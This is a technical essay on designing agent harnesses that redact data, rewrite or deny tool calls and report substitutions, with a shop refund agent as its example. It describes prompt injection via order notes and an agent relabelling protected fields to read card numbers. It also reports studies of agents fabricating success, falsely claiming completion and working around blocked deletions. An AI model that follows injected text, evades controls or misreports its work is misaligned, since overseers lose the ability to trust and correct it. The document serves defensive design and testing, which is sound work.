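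Lee and Lee didn't compare masking with dropping the whole result. Dropping every certificate would also have kept all the names from the model, but it would have left the model without the certificates it needed to answer the ordinary requests. Masking is clearly better for records like these, where the protected values are in known fields.

It failed when protected values appeared elsewhere. Lee and Lee prepared 16 harder cases, in which the value was in free text or a scanned attachment, could be worked out from permitted fields, or appeared only as a fragment. They could measure exposure automatically in seven of these cases, and the value reached the model in all seven. The shop would have the same problem if a customer typed a card number into an order note, because masking the `card_number` column wouldn't affect the note. If the agent doesn't need the notes, the harness should leave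 them out. If it does, the harness can search them for card numbers, but it will miss some.

### Leaks inside refusals

In a separate study, Lee and Lee examined how models leak protected values they have already read. In 52 of 895 adversarial runs with the same nine configurations, the model's final answer contained a protected value. In 27 of those 52, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal. For example, a model might write that it can't disclose that the recipient is Harbour Foods.

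These refusals are a strong reason to redact the value before the model reads it. A better-behaved model may refuse more often, but a refusal that contains the secret still leaks it. Tests that count every refusal as a success would have missed more than half of these leaks. Tests should search every answer, including refusals, for the protected value.

The harness can also expose redacted information in its own messages. If it blocks an email and returns the message "card number 4929… removed", it puts part of the number back into the agent's history. The message should give the type of information and the field, but not the value.

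### Hostile instructions and changed labels

A tool result can also contain instructions from an attacker, who might use an order note to tell the agent to refund $500 to another customer. In earlier research that Lee and Lee cite, agents based on GPT-4 followed such instructions about 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attacker reinforced them. GPT-4 is old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

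The harness could cut out the suspicious sentence or drop the whole result. Cutting the sentence preserves more information, but the harness has to recognise hostile text in an ordinary note, which is harder than masking a known field. The agent may still follow any instruction the harness misses. Lee and Lee tested protecting data, not removing instructions, so their success with named fields is no evidence that cutting out hostile sentences would work.

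When the agent needs only a few facts, the harness can return just those fields, such as the order number, date and total, after checking that each has the expected format. The check limits what an attacker can insert, since a valid date, for example, can't contain a sentence. When the agent needs to understand the note itself, the harness can't reduce it to fields, so the shop should withhold a suspicious note from the agent and have a person read it.

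Field-based redaction also depends on the labels that mark which fields are protected. Lee and Lee simulated six edits that each moved a field to a less protected class without changing the policy text. Each edit reduced the fields covered by the masking rule from three to two. A checker that compared only the old and new policy texts missed all six. If the shop's agent can edit the database's field descriptions, it could relabel `card_number` as public and then read every card number while the redaction rule is still in place. The shop should require a person to approve changes to these labels, as it would for changes to the rule.

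## Building and testing the rewriting step

Redaction, dry runs, soft deletes and smaller payments usually require the harness to change a call before it runs. If that step fails, the forbidden call may run as the agent wrote it. Users have reported rewrites that were dropped without an error, so designers have to test that the changed call is the one that ran.

### Seven steps

When the agent requests `refund(4417, 1200)`, the harness should:

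1. Intercept the call before the payment service receives it.
2. Match it to the shop's $500 refund rule.
3. Construct the substitute, `refund(4417, 500)`.
4. Check the substitute against every rule, including the one that triggered it.
5. Obtain a person's approval if a rule requires it.
6. Execute the substitute, after confirming that nothing relevant has changed since the checks.
7. Record the requested call, the executed call and the outcome.

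The harness should construct the substitute before asking for approval; otherwise the reviewer would approve the wrong call. It should also write the first part of the record before step 6, so that a crash during the payment leaves evidence that money may have gone out.

### Intercepting and matching the call

In Claude Code, a setting called a matcher selects the tools that trigger a hook, and a small mistake in it can stop the hook from ever running. Suppose the shop's refund tool is on a server called `shop` that uses MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Claude Code names the tool `mcp__shop__refund`. According to Anthropic, the matcher `mcp__shop` would match nothing because Claude Code compares it with the tool's full name, so the designer has to write `mcp__shop__.*`. A hook for the Bash shell also never runs on a Windows machine where the agent has only PowerShell.

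Some data reaches the model without a tool call. If a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code normally puts the file's contents directly into the prompt, so a hook that redirects file reads to a masked copy won't run. Anthropic recommends denying access to such files with a permission rule, and advises using permission rules instead of hook filters for any hard limit.

The harness also has to wait for the hook. Claude Code can run hooks in the background, but those hooks can't change the call. When an outside vendor runs the agent, Errico requires the vendor to get the hook's decision before a tool has any side effects.

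### Constructing the substitute

A Claude Code hook changes a call by returning new arguments in a field called `updatedInput`. These replace all the old arguments, so the hook must also return any that should stay the same. If it returns only `amount: 500`, the refund call loses its customer number. That call would probably fail with an error, but a missing optional argument is harder to spot. For example, a shell call can include a time limit and an instruction to run in the background. If the hook returns only the command, the command may run without either.

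Anthropic's guide to hooks in its Agent SDK includes an example that redirects file writes to a sandbox. The hook correctly copies every argument and adds `/sandbox` to the front of the path. The substitution is incomplete, though, because the hook doesn't redirect the reads that follow.

It can also change the same path twice. If the agent sees the new path in a result and uses it in its next write, the hook turns `/sandbox/report.txt` into `/sandbox/sandbox/report.txt`. To prevent this, the rewriting function f should satisfy

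f(f(a)) = f(a)

for every call a. The refund cap does, because capping $500 at $500 changes nothing. The path hook would too if it first resolved the full path and then left paths inside the sandbox alone.

### Checking the changed call

A substitute can break a rule that the original call obeyed. If the shop also forbids partial refunds on gift orders, a $1,200 refund on such an order breaks the daily limit and the $500 substitute breaks the gift rule, so the harness would have to refuse. The harness should also check that each of the substitute's arguments has the right type and a permitted value, as Errico requires for ordinary calls.

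Claude Code runs hooks before its normal permission checks, so those checks should apply to the arguments as changed by the hook. A rule that denies a call takes priority over a hook that allows it. A designer can test the order by adding a temporary rule that forbids only the substitute. If the substitute still runs, the harness is checking the original call.

The same problem can arise in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook changes a command after the classifier approves it, nothing has reviewed the new command. The harness should review the new command or deny it. A denial for this reason would mean only that the command changed after review, so the new command could still be harmless.

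Anthropic documents that Claude Code's auto mode can deny a call without a verdict from the classifier. When this happens, Claude Code ignores a hook's request to let the model retry. A designer who sees these denials should check whether a hook is changing calls after review, since resending the same request would only repeat the change.

OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes another order of checks in its platform for running AI agents. The platform's "trusted" policies, which can enforce limits such as budgets, run before ordinary hooks. A spending limit set there would therefore check the refund before an ordinary hook changed the amount. To check the new amount, the designer can put the rewrite in the trusted policy or repeat the spending check after the last rewrite.

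### Two hooks that change the same call

Suppose the agent has copied a card number into the refund call's note. One hook reduces the amount from $1,200 to $500, and another masks the card number. In OpenClaw, each hook receives the original call, and OpenClaw uses the last set of arguments returned. If the masking hook runs last, the card number is masked but the amount is still $1,200. If the refund hook runs last, the amount is $500 but the card number is unmasked.

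Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, so a designer can't rely on one hook receiving another's changes there either. The simplest solution is to put both changes in one function, which caps the amount, masks the note and returns a single set of arguments. Errico requires a system to suspend an action when rules with the same priority produce conflicting decisions. A harness could likewise suspend a call that has two different rewrites.

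### Approval and execution

When a hook in OpenClaw requests approval for a tool call, the platform freezes the call's arguments. Later hooks can block the call but can't change it. If nobody responds to the request, OpenClaw denies the call. A reviewer who approves a $500 refund can therefore be sure that no later hook will raise it to $1,200, provided the approval screen shows the rewritten call.

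But freezing the arguments doesn't stop other facts from changing. Suppose a reviewer approves the $500 refund at 10:00, while the payment service is offline. At 10:05 the customer's bank reverses the original charge, so the shop no longer owes anything. When the payment service comes back at 10:10, the frozen call still matches what the reviewer approved, but running it would give the customer the money twice.

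Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an "evaluation-execution gap", in which the facts behind a decision change before the agent acts on it. In their example, an insurance agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that requires senior review from $5,000. Before the payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. They distinguish an approval, which is the recorded decision, from an allowance, which is the controller's current permission to execute it. The controller lists every fact the decision used. If any of them changes, the allowance lapses and stays invalid even if the fact returns to its old value. The final check and the execution must also happen together, so that no relevant update can arrive between them.

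For the refund, the list would include the amount the shop owes, any dispute over the order, the day's earlier refunds and the version of the refund rule. The bank's reversal changes the amount owed, so the harness holds the payment.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves, comparing it with a system that never rechecked an approval. Of the 23 actions that the final state of the cases ruled out, 15 took effect without rechecks and one took effect with them. That one got through because the facts changed after the system had sent it. Rechecking also made more work for people, who had to review 14 of the 43 proposed actions instead of 5.

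The comparison favours Bhadane and colleagues' design because the other system couldn't recheck anything. They acknowledge that a policy check just before execution could catch many of the same changes. They also used scripted actions instead of a live agent, and none of the cases involved substitution. The test therefore supports a final check but doesn't show that the shop needs the whole system.

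They also tested how much the controller should track. In five cases where only irrelevant facts changed, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new evaluations and cancelled five valid allowances. The version that tracked only relevant facts did neither. The shop's harness should ignore a change to the customer's phone number. But if the designer forgets to list a fact that matters, the harness will keep an allowance that should have lapsed.

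### When the original call runs anyway

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has hooks that can rewrite calls. The bug report *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)* describes a test in which a hook tried to replace a new file's contents with a marker. Cursor received and logged the new contents but wrote the original text to disk. Someone replying on Cursor's behalf reproduced the fault and explained that the hook could change the file's path but not its contents, although rewrites of shell commands worked. The test hook also requested the user's approval, a setting that Cursor accepted but didn't enforce.

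The reply reported the fault to Cursor's developers but didn't announce a fix, so designers should test the version they use. It suggested two workarounds. One is to have another hook edit the file after Cursor writes it, but another program could read the original text on disk before the edit. The other, which is safer, is to block the write and have the agent send corrected contents.

*Exit 3 `updatedInput` mutations silently dropped in permissive Claude Code Bash modes* (2026) describes a similar problem with RTK, a tool that replaces shell commands with versions that produce shorter output. A user found that some of RTK's rewrites had no effect when Claude Code could run shell commands without asking. The user cited the session log, which contained the original command, and the output, which was in the original, longer format. The output is the better evidence, because an agent's history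 contains the requested call even when a rewrite succeeds.

The hook had returned `updatedInput` without a decision to allow, deny or ask about the call. The user inferred that Claude Code drops such a rewrite when it doesn't prompt for approval. This is plausible, since Anthropic's Agent SDK guide requires an "allow" decision with `updatedInput`. The report was still open in July 2026. For RTK, a lost rewrite only makes the output longer, but for the shop it could result in a $1,200 payment. Adding "allow" also approves the changed call automatically, so a hook shouldn't add it if a person still needs to approve the call.

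Some harnesses don't support rewriting for every tool. OpenClaw rejects rewrites of calls to Codex's built-in tools, though hooks can still block those calls. In Claude Code, a hook for Bash also runs on shell commands the agent starts with the Monitor tool, but the hook's `updatedInput` has no effect on those commands unless its matcher includes Monitor. A designer should find out which tools support rewriting and block forbidden calls to the others.

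The hook itself can also fail. By default, if a Claude Code hook crashes, times out or has a misspelled file path, the original call continues to the normal permission checks. A hook that reports an error with exit code 1, as programs usually do, doesn't block the call either, because Claude Code blocks only on code 2. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes Claude Code block the call after crashes, timeouts and most other failures.

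This setting doesn't catch every lost rewrite. The hook returns its changes as JSON, a structured text format. If the shell prints a greeting before the JSON, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text. According to Anthropic, plain text doesn't count as a failure, so Claude Code ignores the rewrite and lets the call continue.

Errico prohibits any mode in which a failure lets actions bypass the policy. To meet this requirement, the shop needs a limit outside the hook. The payment service could reject any refund over $500 that lacks a reviewer's approval. Errico also recommends limiting credentials to the current operation, and a credential that allows a single payment of up to $500 would have the same effect. With either limit in place, if the rewrite is lost, the $1,200 call fails with an error and no money moves.

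### The refund rule in pseudocode

The following function handles an unreviewed refund. It combines the cap with the checks against repeated, simultaneous and disputed payments.

```
handle_refund(call):
    lock the customer's records until this function ends

    if the log contains call.id:
        return the logged result

    requested = call.arguments
    if a review is open for requested.order:
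        return refuse(call, "This order is awaiting review")

    r = unreviewed refunds to this customer today,
        including pending ones
    executed = copy of requested
    executed.amount = min(requested.amount, 500 - r)

    if executed.amount <= 0:
        return refuse(call, "Daily limit reached")
    if confirmed debt on this order < executed.amount:
        return refuse(call, "The claim needs review")
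    if any rule forbids executed:
        return refuse(call, "No permitted refund")

    log call.id, requested, executed, rule, "pending"
    if executed.amount < requested.amount:
        open a review for requested.order

    outcome = pay(executed, key = call.id)
    log outcome
    return requested, executed, outcome
```

`refuse` logs the requested call and the reason, then returns the reason. If any error occurs before `pay`, the harness must refuse the call and send nothing.

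The pending log entry reserves the money, and the harness marks the entry as failed if the payment fails. If the payment service doesn't respond, the entry stays pending because the money may already have gone out. The harness can then resend the request with the same idempotency key, if the payment service supports such keys. Bhadane and colleagues point out that without a key, a valid retry after a lost reply could repeat the payment.

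The lock has to cover code that changes the customer's debts, as well as simultaneous refunds. Otherwise the bank's reversal could arrive after the debt check but before the payment.

The function opens the review before it pays, so a crash can't leave the remaining $700 without a reviewer. The reviewer has to look up how much the shop paid, because the $500 payment may have failed. While the review is open, the harness also holds `close_ticket`.

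### Logging and testing

AARM's receipts require only one set of parameters, so the shop has to add a second. Each log entry should contain the call's identifier, the requested and executed arguments, the rule and its version, any approval, and the outcome. For a refusal, the entry should show explicitly that no call ran.

The harness should confirm the executed arguments with the payment service instead of copying them from the hook's output. In the Cursor report, the log contained the hook's output even though the rewrite never took effect. The response to the user isn't a reliable record either. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* describes a gateway, placed between applications and models, that can "rewrite" a response when the model isn't allowed to use a tool. In its example, the user gets an ordinary answer saying that the model can't fetch live weather, with no sign that a rule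 was applied.

Errico describes tests that the shop can adapt. One submits a forbidden action and checks that nothing happened and that the system produced a receipt. Another sets up a policy for each of the five decisions, including MODIFY, and checks that the system enforces it. A third runs several actions and checks that the policy engine has access to the record of earlier ones. The daily limit depends on that record.

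Unless stated otherwise, each test of the refund rule below starts with a customer who is owed $1,200 on the order and has had no refunds that day.

| Test | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Request $1,200 | The ledger shows one $500 payment, and a review is open |
| Request $400 | The shop pays $400, with every argument unchanged |
| Make the hook crash, time out, fail to start or print text before its JSON | No payment in any of the four cases |
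| Forbid partial refunds on the order, then request $1,200 | No payment |
| Send the same $1,200 call twice with the same identifier | One $500 payment |
| Request the remaining $700 after the $500 payment | A refusal, with the total still at $500 |
| Send two $1,200 requests for different orders at the same time | A total of $500 |
| Add a second hook that masks the refund's note | A $500 payment with a masked note, or no payment |
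| Approve a $500 refund, then reverse the original charge before execution | No payment |
| Drop the payment service's reply, then retry | One $500 payment, which the log shows as pending until the retry succeeds |

After each test, the designer should compare the log with the payment service's ledger. The log should contain both the forbidden call and its substitute, and the executed amount should match the ledger.

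Other tools need their own tests, because a harness may apply rewrites to one tool and ignore them for another. The Cursor user's method works well. The tester asks the agent to write a distinctive phrase to a file, has the hook replace it with another, and opens the file to see which phrase it contains. An update can change how hooks behave, so the shop should repeat these tests in a test environment before installing a new version of the harness.

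## What to tell the agent

The agent learns about a substitution only from the result the harness returns. Suppose the agent requests the permanent deletion of customer 4417's account, and the designer wants a soft delete instead. The harness can run the soft delete and conceal the change, run it and tell the agent, or refuse the request and let the agent request the soft delete itself.

### How a false belief spreads

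Suppose the harness conceals the change:

1. The agent requests a permanent deletion. The harness runs a soft delete and returns "success".
2. The agent's history now contains a request for permanent deletion followed by the word "success". The agent notes in the shop's records that the account no longer exists and emails the customer to confirm it.
3. Later in the conversation, the customer asks for a new account with the same email address. The agent searches for the old account and finds nothing, which fits what it already believes.
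4. The agent tries to create the new account. The database rejects it because the hidden row still holds the address.

The agent now has conflicting evidence, and it could reasonably respond in any of three ways. It may repeat the deletion, which returns "success" and changes nothing. It may work around the error by registering a slightly different address, or by removing the row with another tool, which would carry out the forbidden deletion. Or it may tell the customer that somebody else must be using their address.

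By then, the false belief is also recorded outside the conversation, in the shop's records and the customer's inbox, where other people will trust it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this happened in a flight booking. The agent said it could see the reservation details, although it had never taken the snapshot that would have shown them. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. That agent invented its evidence, whereas a silent substitution gives the agent misleading evidence, but the later steps are the same.

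The first result the agent receives matters most. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and traces these to the agent accepting the bad data, before any retry. The agent can then use that data as an argument in later calls, a pattern that *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tracks in agents that receive stand-ins for blocked tools. It can also wrongly report success to the user. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated jobs in personal apps, and found false claims of completion in 75.8% of failures among agents designed to signal when they had finished.

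### Experiments with silently wrong results

Researchers have tested whether agents notice when a tool returns a false result without an error message. An early experiment, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a broken calculator and found that they could learn to doubt it if the prompt encouraged them to.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 longer jobs, such as booking travel and trading shares in simulated systems. Each faulty run contained one fault. In some runs a tool returned an error, such as a timeout. In others it returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

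| Result of the call | Runs in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems when the call has worked, so 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values.

Two remedies didn't help. Models that reason at length before answering noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but recovered no more often. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, but detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This part of the experiment covered only two closely related models, so other instructions might work better.

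After receiving a wrong value, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2% of runs, usually with different arguments. An honest agent splitting a refund to get around a per-call cap would also repeat the call with different arguments.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied agents that analyse data. The researchers' software ran each tool correctly and then altered the result, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. This cut the success rate by 26–39 percentage points across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks.

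The agents could recover if a later check returned the truth. In a controlled test with 24 tasks, Tao and Yin gave agents a second attempt, either starting afresh or reviewing the first answer. All 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews were correct when the evidence was clean, but none were correct when it was corrupted. In a broader test, where later results could also be false, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned corrupted evidence.

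This makes a soft delete more likely to mislead the agent than a smaller refund. The agent can check a refund in the ledger and find $500. If it checks a deletion by searching for the account, it will find nothing, so telling it to verify its work would only make it more confident that the deletion was permanent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether an action has taken effect before repeating it. For a permanent deletion, that check has to include soft-deleted records.

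In both experiments, the tool did what the agent asked and the researchers falsified the report, whereas in a silent substitution the harness changes the action and the report may be literally true. Kraishan's agents sometimes had a clue, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, but a report like "refund successful" contains none. Agents may therefore notice silent substitutions even less often than they noticed the falsified reports.

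Better models may be harder to mislead. On Tao and Yin's numerical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 68–85% of the altered versions, depending on the framework, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 32–62%. Neither experiment included the strongest models available in late 2026.

No published experiment appears to compare silent and disclosed substitution. The closest is *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which studied tools that failed to return a value. Depending on the prompt, agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When one sentence naming a failure state was added to the prompt, dishonest answers fell by about a factor of ten. This is a good reason to expect disclosure to work, but the effect could be smaller for substitution because a changed action is harder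 to describe than a missing value.

### Four possible replies

After the request to delete account 4417 permanently, the harness could return any of these:

| Reply | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Silent substitution | "Success." |
| Disclosed substitution | "Requested: permanent deletion. Executed: soft delete. The account is hidden and recoverable for 30 days. Permanent deletion awaits review." |
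| Denial with a reason | "Not executed. This agent may not delete accounts permanently." |
| Denial with alternatives | "Not executed. This agent may not delete accounts permanently. It may soft-delete the account or ask a reviewer to approve permanent deletion." |

The disclosed substitution takes the account out of use immediately, even if the agent is too weak to plan another step. But the harness has to select a substitute without being sure it suits the customer. After either denial, the agent has to choose, and it may have information the harness lacks, such as whether the customer wants their data erased or just no longer shops there. If the agent then requests a soft delete, its history contains the call that ran.

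Telling the agent why a call was denied may not be enough for it to finish the task. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail whose denials tell the agent which requirement the call failed. Models corrected their calls more often after these denials than after bare ones, but their success rate on whole tasks didn't change significantly. In Kraishan's experiment, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Agents reached the expected final state in 39.9% of those runs, compared with 63.3% agreement between two runs without faults. A denial that names no alternative leaves an agent in a similar position, since repeating the call can't help.

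The agent also has to act on the advice. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes refusals that named the fields missing from a call. One model sent the same faulty call four more times, while another tried four other faulty versions. The study concludes that the failed call, which stays in the model's history, may do more harm than a badly worded refusal message.

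A reply's effect also depends on where it appears, so a designer can't judge it from its text alone. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) presented the same error in the tool's result, in a separate note from the runtime, or as a new user message, and found that the placement changed whether agents recovered. When the tool's result reported a temporary error, five of six small open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response.

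A harness that denies calls needs to limit further attempts. The harness in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns corrective feedback until the agent reaches a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) gives the agent an explicit choice between refusing the task and revising the call, and checks the call again if the agent revises it. The shop should also let the agent ask a reviewer, because the customer may be entitled to an action that the rule forbids the agent to take itself.

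### Steering the agent to a permitted call

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for naming alternatives. Their system represents an agent's work as database tables, with one table for each tool's inputs and another for its outputs. A tool call becomes a request to add a row to an input table. Before running the call, the system checks the new row and traces where its values came from.

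In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. To check out, the agent has to read an email containing a verification code, and another email tells it to buy diet pills too. The call to buy the pills looks normal because the product number is valid, but the policy requires the product to come from the user's order history, and the pills came from an advertisement.

The system then does the following:

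1. It blocks the call.
2. It returns the condition that the call failed, a message such as "Buy shirt from order history", and the tables that the agent may use as sources.
3. The agent writes a new call as a database statement that copies the arguments from those tables.
4. The system checks the values and their source again. If they pass, it runs the call. Otherwise, it reports the new violation.

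The agent chooses the replacement, but in a form the system can check. For the shop's refund, an equivalent reply would tell the agent the daily limit, the amount already paid today and the confirmed amount owed on the order, so it could work out a permitted refund.

Summers and colleagues compared Environment Steering with nine existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. These included defences that fix a plan in advance, restrict the available tools, or try to detect hostile text. With the model Qwen3 235B, each of the nine either stopped many attacks but interfered with ordinary work, or preserved ordinary work but let many attacks through. With Environment Steering, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

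A further test is more useful for choosing a reply, because it kept the method of enforcement the same and changed only what happened after a violation:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2% |
| Return "You have violated a security policy" | −10.5% |
| Return the failed condition and permitted sources | +6.5% |

Attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three responses, because the block itself protected the user. The message to the agent determined whether it could finish the job.

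Summers and colleagues also tested five models on four benchmarks. Average attack success fell from 30–74% without a defence to 0.2–14%, depending on the benchmark. Task success rose by 12.7% on AgentDojo and 6.5% on AgentDyn, but Kimi K2.5 did worse on AgentDojo because some overly strict policies blocked safe calls.

The messages may have had an unfair advantage, though, because a language model wrote each task's policies after reading the user's request. "Buy shirt from order history" therefore contains both the rule and a reminder of how to do the job. A shop would write its refund rule before any customer asked for a refund, so its messages couldn't include such specific hints. The comparison of responses also used only one model, and none of the nine rival defences returned this kind of corrective advice.

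The attacks also made recovery easier than it would be in the shop. The user wanted a shirt, which the rules allowed, so the agent only had to return to its original task. When the shop forbids the deletion the customer asked for, no permitted call fully completes the job. Summers and colleagues make a strong case for specific denials over vague ones, but they didn't test disclosed substitution.

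For now, the choice between denying a call and substituting a safer one depends on whether the agent has a real decision to make. A soft delete may not suit the customer, so the harness should deny the permanent deletion and name the alternatives. The largest permitted refund can be calculated, so making the agent submit a new request adds a step and another chance of failure. If the debt isn't in dispute, it is better for the harness to pay the $500 and disclose the change.

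### When silence is the default

A designer can create a silent substitution by accident. A Claude Code hook that changes a call's arguments can also allow the call and attach a reason. The designer might write "Refund capped at $500" as the reason and expect the agent to read it. According to Anthropic, the destination of the reason depends on the decision:

| Text from the hook | Who receives it |
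|---|---|
| Reason for "deny" | The model |
| Reason for "ask" | The user, in the permission prompt |
| Reason for "allow" | The debug log only |
| `additionalContext` | The model, next to the tool's result |

The hook must put the explanation in `additionalContext` for the agent to see it. Otherwise, the designer would see the explanation in the log and could easily assume that the agent had seen it too.

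Some designs hide the substitution from the agent by definition. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a "Modify" operation that rewrites an action and returns the changed version to the agent "as if it had been the original". If the harness also rewrites the agent's history, the agent will at least see the call that ran. But if that history shows only a successful $500 refund, the agent can't tell from it that it asked for $1,200, or that the shop still has to decide on the other $700. The architecture's own example is safer because it replaces a sensitive identifier with a token that the tool and the agent can both keep using.

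RTK, the tool that shortens the output of shell commands, also hides its rewrites. RTK's *Claude Code Hooks* notes that the "agent doesn't know RTK is involved". This is harmless as long as the shorter output contains everything the agent needs. An agent listing the changed files in a project can draw the same conclusions from a compact list as from a long one, and the project ends up in the same state either way. RTK isn't completely hidden, because its installer adds a ten-line file about it to the agent's standing instructions.

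A useful test for whether to tell the agent about a rewrite is whether knowing would change what it does or says. The agent would act differently if it knew the harness had removed the line describing a failed test from a test report, or had run the tests on an old copy of the code, but not if the harness had only removed blank lines from the report. When a rewrite changes what a tool call does, knowing almost always matters, because the agent's next step depends on what has happened.

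### The case for hiding a substitution

The agent may be working for an attacker, for example because it followed instructions hidden in an order note. An honest result then helps the attacker. If it states that the limit is $500 per customer per day, the attacker can direct the agent to make smaller payments to many customers. A false "success" might lead the attacker to stop trying, which would give the shop time to find the note and freeze the accounts.

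But the harness usually can't distinguish a compromised agent from an honest one that has requested the same refund. If it falsely tells both that the refund went through, honest agents will send customers false confirmations and close their tickets. The deception may also soon be discovered, because the attacker's accomplice can check a bank balance and the agent can read the ledger. To keep it up, the harness would have to falsify those readings too.

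If the shop has good evidence that an agent is compromised, it should stop the agent and alert a person. It could also move the whole job to a sandbox, where later readings would match and no real customer would receive an email. Returning a false result for one call while the agent keeps its access to live systems has the disadvantages of both approaches.

Keeping a limit secret also adds little if the harness can enforce it. Knowing about the refund cap doesn't let an agent exceed it, and a further limit on the total paid to all customers would cap payments spread across accounts. A rule that looks for patterns in text is easier to evade. The document filter that Lee and Lee tested missed some secret values when hyphens replaced the spaces. If a harness reported exactly which pattern it had matched, an attacker could avoid that pattern on the next attempt.

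In the Environment Steering experiment, agents completed fewer tasks with the vague message than with the specific one. The secrecy brought no visible gain in security, since attack success was already close to zero. However, the planted instructions were fixed in advance and couldn't adapt to the messages, so the experiment doesn't show what a persistent attacker would learn from them. Wording can also affect whether an agent gives up. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a search tool's refusal determined whether agents declined to answer.

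A middle course is to disclose the effect but not the rule. The harness can report that the shop paid $500 and that $700 awaits review, without explaining how it set the amount. An honest agent can then continue correctly. This does little to hide a refund cap, because anyone can guess the cap from the payment. It works better for fraud checks, where "payment on hold for review" describes the effect without revealing which detail triggered the hold. Holds must also be common enough that a single hold doesn't reveal a secret investigation.

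### A result message for the refund

After the harness replaces the $1,200 refund with a $500 payment, it could return this result:

```
{
  "status": "partly_completed",
  "requested_amount": 1200,
  "paid_amount": 500,
  "outstanding_amount": 700,
  "outstanding_status": "awaiting_review",
  "retry_allowed": false,
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "message": "The shop paid $500 of the requested $1,200.
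              The remaining $700 is unpaid and awaits review.
              The system will refuse another refund request
              for this order while the review is open."
}
```

The status should be separate from both "success" and an ordinary error. If it were "success", the agent might miss the substitution, since Kraishan's agents reacted to explicit errors far more reliably than to the content of results. An ordinary error could lead the agent to tell the customer that the shop had paid nothing.

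The three amounts let the agent answer the customer without subtracting or searching its history. The message also explains what will happen if the agent tries again. This is longer than a plain "do not retry", but it follows Anthropic's advice that hook designers write facts instead of commands. Text that looks like an outside command can trigger Claude's defences against hostile instructions, and Claude may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as information.

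The harness has to write this message after the refund. A Claude Code hook that runs before the call has the amount it requested, but runs too early to report whether the refund succeeded. It can save the agent's original arguments under the call's identifier. A second hook, which runs after a successful call, can look them up and use `updatedToolOutput` to replace the payment service's bare "success" with the full result. Adding a note next to the original result would leave the agent with two descriptions of the same refund.

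For Claude Code's built-in tools, the replacement output must have the same structure as the tool's normal output. If it doesn't, Claude Code ignores it and gives the model the original result, so a formatting mistake can hide a substitution that was meant to be disclosed. Claude Code doesn't check the structure for tools on MCP servers, such as the shop's refund tool.

If the payment service doesn't reply, the harness should first look for the payment in the ledger. If the outcome is still unclear, it should report the paid amount as unknown and tell the agent not to assume that the payment succeeded or failed. Claiming that the $500 went through would create the same kind of false belief that the message is meant to prevent.

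The timestamp matters when a conversation resumes, because Claude Code replays the text that a hook added earlier instead of running the hook again. The agent could then read that $700 awaits review after a reviewer has already paid it. The agent should look up the review's current status before telling the customer about it.

### Testing the replies

A shop can run the missing comparison itself with a test system that includes customers who are owed money, and a harness that can return each of the four replies to the same forbidden refund request. The harness pays $500 for the silent and disclosed substitutions, and pays nothing for the two denials unless the agent makes a new, permitted request.

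After the agent has written its final message, the tester asks, "How much has the shop paid on this order, and how much does it still owe?" The agent should have no tools at this point. Otherwise it could look up the answer, and the test wouldn't show what it believed when it wrote to the customer. The tester should also score the final message, because a direct question may prompt the agent to reconsider something it told the customer.

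Ordinary code should compare both answers with the ledger for that run. A second language model is a poor judge because a confident claim of completion can mislead it as easily as it misleads a person. The test should also record whether the agent repeated the refund, tried another route, closed the ticket or got the customer any money. Without that last measure, a reply that made the agent give up could look best because the agent would have little to misreport.

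In some runs, the agent should request a permitted $400 refund, which the harness pays unchanged. These runs show how often agents get the amounts wrong or report problems that don't exist, even when the harness hasn't altered the call.

To detect a fall in the error rate from p₁ = 20% to p₂ = 10%, the test needs about 200 runs per reply. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula is

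n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, here 15%. This gives n ≈ 199, or about 800 runs for all four replies. With only 50 runs per reply, a difference of this size could easily go unnoticed.

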